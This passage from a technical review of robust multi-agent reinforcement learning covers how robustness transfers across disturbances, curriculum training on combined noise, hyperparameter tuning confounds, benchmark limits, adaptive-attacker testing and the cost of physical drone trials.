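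None of these teams had trained against a disturbance, so the correlations concern robustness that arose by accident. Robustness from deliberate training might carry over better or worse. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for single agents, with 14 robust methods and 6 ordinary ones. Some robustness carried over, but the disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, a method trained against false observations also led under altered actions, and one trained with randomised physics also led when actions took effect late.

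On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference return, the robust methods' average advantage fell from 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels to 5.1 at the most severe. Robust performance did not guarantee safety. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods performed equally well, but one stayed within its safety limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Robustness may not even carry over to the same disturbance at a different strength. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, single agents trained against attacks of one strength did poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with random strengths helped over a wider range of strengths.

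### Training on two disturbances at once

If robustness carries over poorly, designers can train for several disturbances together. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, did this with a curriculum, a training plan that starts with easy problems and gradually makes them harder. They started from the method of Zhang and colleagues, which trains agents against a simulated nature, and added random noise to two of three signals: rewards, observations and actions. For observations and actions, training works like this:

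1. The team trains without noise until it succeeds.
2. The program raises the noise on the actions by one step, and the team trains until it succeeds again.
3. The program skips any higher levels that the team can already handle.
4. It does the same for the observations, then returns to the actions, until the team can't learn at a higher level of either.

In cooperative navigation, one of the tasks Zhang and colleagues had used, the curriculum raised the observation noise a team could handle from 0.5 to 1.1 when that was the only disturbance. For action noise, the limit rose only from 2.0 to about 2.4. The table shows success rates after training on both kinds of noise together.

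| Observation noise | Action noise 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 80% | 60% | 26% |

The team succeeded 93% of the time with the highest observation noise alone and 96% with the highest action noise alone. If the two caused failures independently, the team would succeed about 89% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 26% of the time. Testing each disturbance separately can therefore greatly overestimate how well a team will do when the disturbances occur together. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem for single agents, where combined disturbances reduced two of the strongest robust methods to less than half their normal scores.

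The table has no results for a team trained on both kinds of noise without a curriculum, so it doesn't show how much the gradual increase helped. In two other small tasks, the highest level of each disturbance that agents could handle was usually lower when they trained on two disturbances than when they trained with a curriculum for one. Agrawal and colleagues don't report results for all three disturbances together, because combining them makes learning difficult and reduces final robustness.

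### How much can tuning explain?

Comparisons between training methods also depend on hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and network size. Li and colleagues varied 15 of them, one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice among the three algorithms did.

Several standard practices reduced all three scores on average. One is parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network. Sharing speeds up learning, but makes it harder for agents to specialise and may give them all the same weaknesses. Two others are generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines reward estimates over different numbers of steps, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. Making the critic learn faster than the policy improved the scores, as did using the Leaky ReLU activation function.

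These averages do not hold in every case. The paper says sharing hurts in traffic control because the agents differ, but its appendix reports that sharing helps there because the agents are alike. When the researchers analysed combinations of settings, Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE both received negative weights, so the benefit each has alone may disappear in combination.

Choosing the best settings for each task produced large average gains for both the ordinary algorithms and the versions trained with ERNIE, the defence that penalises abrupt changes in a policy.

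| Training | Cooperation | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithms | +53% | +35% | +60% |
| With ERNIE | +89% | +66% | +83% |

Each percentage is the gain divided by the default team's improvement over an untrained team. If, under attack, the default team scores only 1 point more than an untrained team, a gain of 3 points counts as 300%. This is one reason a single setting could change robustness by as much as 1,123% in one task.

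The gains for the ordinary algorithms are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they report. If twenty settings were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best score would still be about 1.9 standard errors above average. The same problem affects early stopping, which keeps the version of a team with the highest combined score instead of the last one. Early stopping raised robustness by 14% and the other two scores by less than 3%. The ERNIE results are better evidence, because the researchers had chosen those settings on teams trained without ERNIE.

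Beating an untuned baseline is therefore weak evidence that a new defence is an improvement. Suppose an ordinary team scores 100 under attack with default settings and 135 after tuning, while a carefully tuned new defence scores 130. The defence beats the default team by 30% but scores slightly below the tuned one. In a fair comparison, every method gets the same tuning effort, and researchers choose settings on one set of disturbances and report results on another. The percentages in the table don't show whether ERNIE would still beat an ordinary algorithm if both were tuned, since each row is measured from its own starting point.

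### What the usual test environments measure

Researchers mostly compare methods in three kinds of simulation. In StarCraft micromanagement, each agent controls one unit in a short battle against the game's built-in opponent. In particle worlds, simple agents move on a plane. In multi-agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of a single robot. According to Hu and colleagues, StarCraft tasks have 3 to 27 agents and particle worlds have 2 to 6.

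The designs that work well differ between these environments. Li and colleagues trained MAPPO in all three without disturbances and switched off one standard practice at a time. The table gives the average return, where higher is better.

| Task | All three practices | No sharing | No GAE | No PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three marines | 18.6 | 11.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Particle world, covering landmarks | −27.6 | −27.3 | −26.1 | −31.9 |
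| MuJoCo, four-legged robot | 12,256 | 17,261 | 8,253 | 8,716 |
| MuJoCo, running robot | 19,273 | 28,280 | 6,629 | 8,876 |

A designer who learned from StarCraft that sharing is essential would lose about 30% of the return in the two MuJoCo tasks.

The environments also limit what a hostile agent can do. In MuJoCo, a hostile agent acts like a faulty motor, because all the agents are parts of the same body. In StarCraft, it can't shoot its teammates. A high score there shows that a team can cope with lost or misleading help, but doesn't show whether it can cope with a direct attack from a member.

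Newer benchmarks offer more disturbances but don't always apply them to teams. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to five robot hands playing a piano and can combine disturbances of observations, actions, rewards and physics. However, its 216 robustness tasks are separate from its 144 multi-agent tasks, so that each task varies only one factor. This makes the results easier to interpret, but no task tests a team under disturbance.

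### Testing with an attacker that adapts

Testing against a weak attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a single-agent controller trained with random disturbances did well when tested with them, but an adversary then found sequences of disturbances within the same limits that substantially reduced its performance. Random noise rarely pushes in the same harmful direction for many steps in a row, but an attacker can.

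A fixed attacker causes a similar problem if the team has trained against it. The repaired Go programs beat the adversaries they had trained against but lost many games to new ones trained against the repaired version. An adaptive test therefore has to train a new attacker after the defence is finished. If the team relies on a belief network or a message filter, the attacker should be able to train against that too. The attacker should also try to lower the team's total return, because an attack that only changes an agent's next action may do little harm.

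Even a newly trained attacker can get stuck on a weak strategy, so evaluators should train it several times and report the most damaging run. They can also check whether a larger attack budget does more damage. If it doesn't, the attacker is probably too weak for the test to be good evidence about the defence.

The study by Li and colleagues meets some of these requirements, since it includes attackers that learn how to harm a fixed team. But its main measure of robustness is an average, so a team that scores 90 under twelve disturbances and 0 under a thirteenth would still score 83.

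### From simulators to real machines

The four environments that Li and colleagues call "real-world" are all simulators. The robot hands and drones are modelled on real hardware, and the voltage tasks, which have 6 to 38 agents, use public data from power networks. The traffic tasks are the least realistic, using an artificial grid of 25 intersections and a line of eight vehicles. The researchers left out the only task based on a real road network, 28 intersections in Monaco, because its agents have different observations and actions.

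Measuring disturbances on real hardware can make simulated tests more realistic. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls a two-armed robot from camera images, and marked on their results how strong each disturbance was on the real robot. In simulation, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Hardware measurements could also help designers choose the size of an uncertainty set.

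Physical tests of whole teams take much more work. In the drone experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues, 17 of 18 flights succeeded, but with so few flights, the true success rate could be as low as 73% at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of flights fail would take about 300 consecutive successful flights. Testing thirteen kinds of disturbance separately would therefore take about 3,900 flights, and testing combinations would take more.
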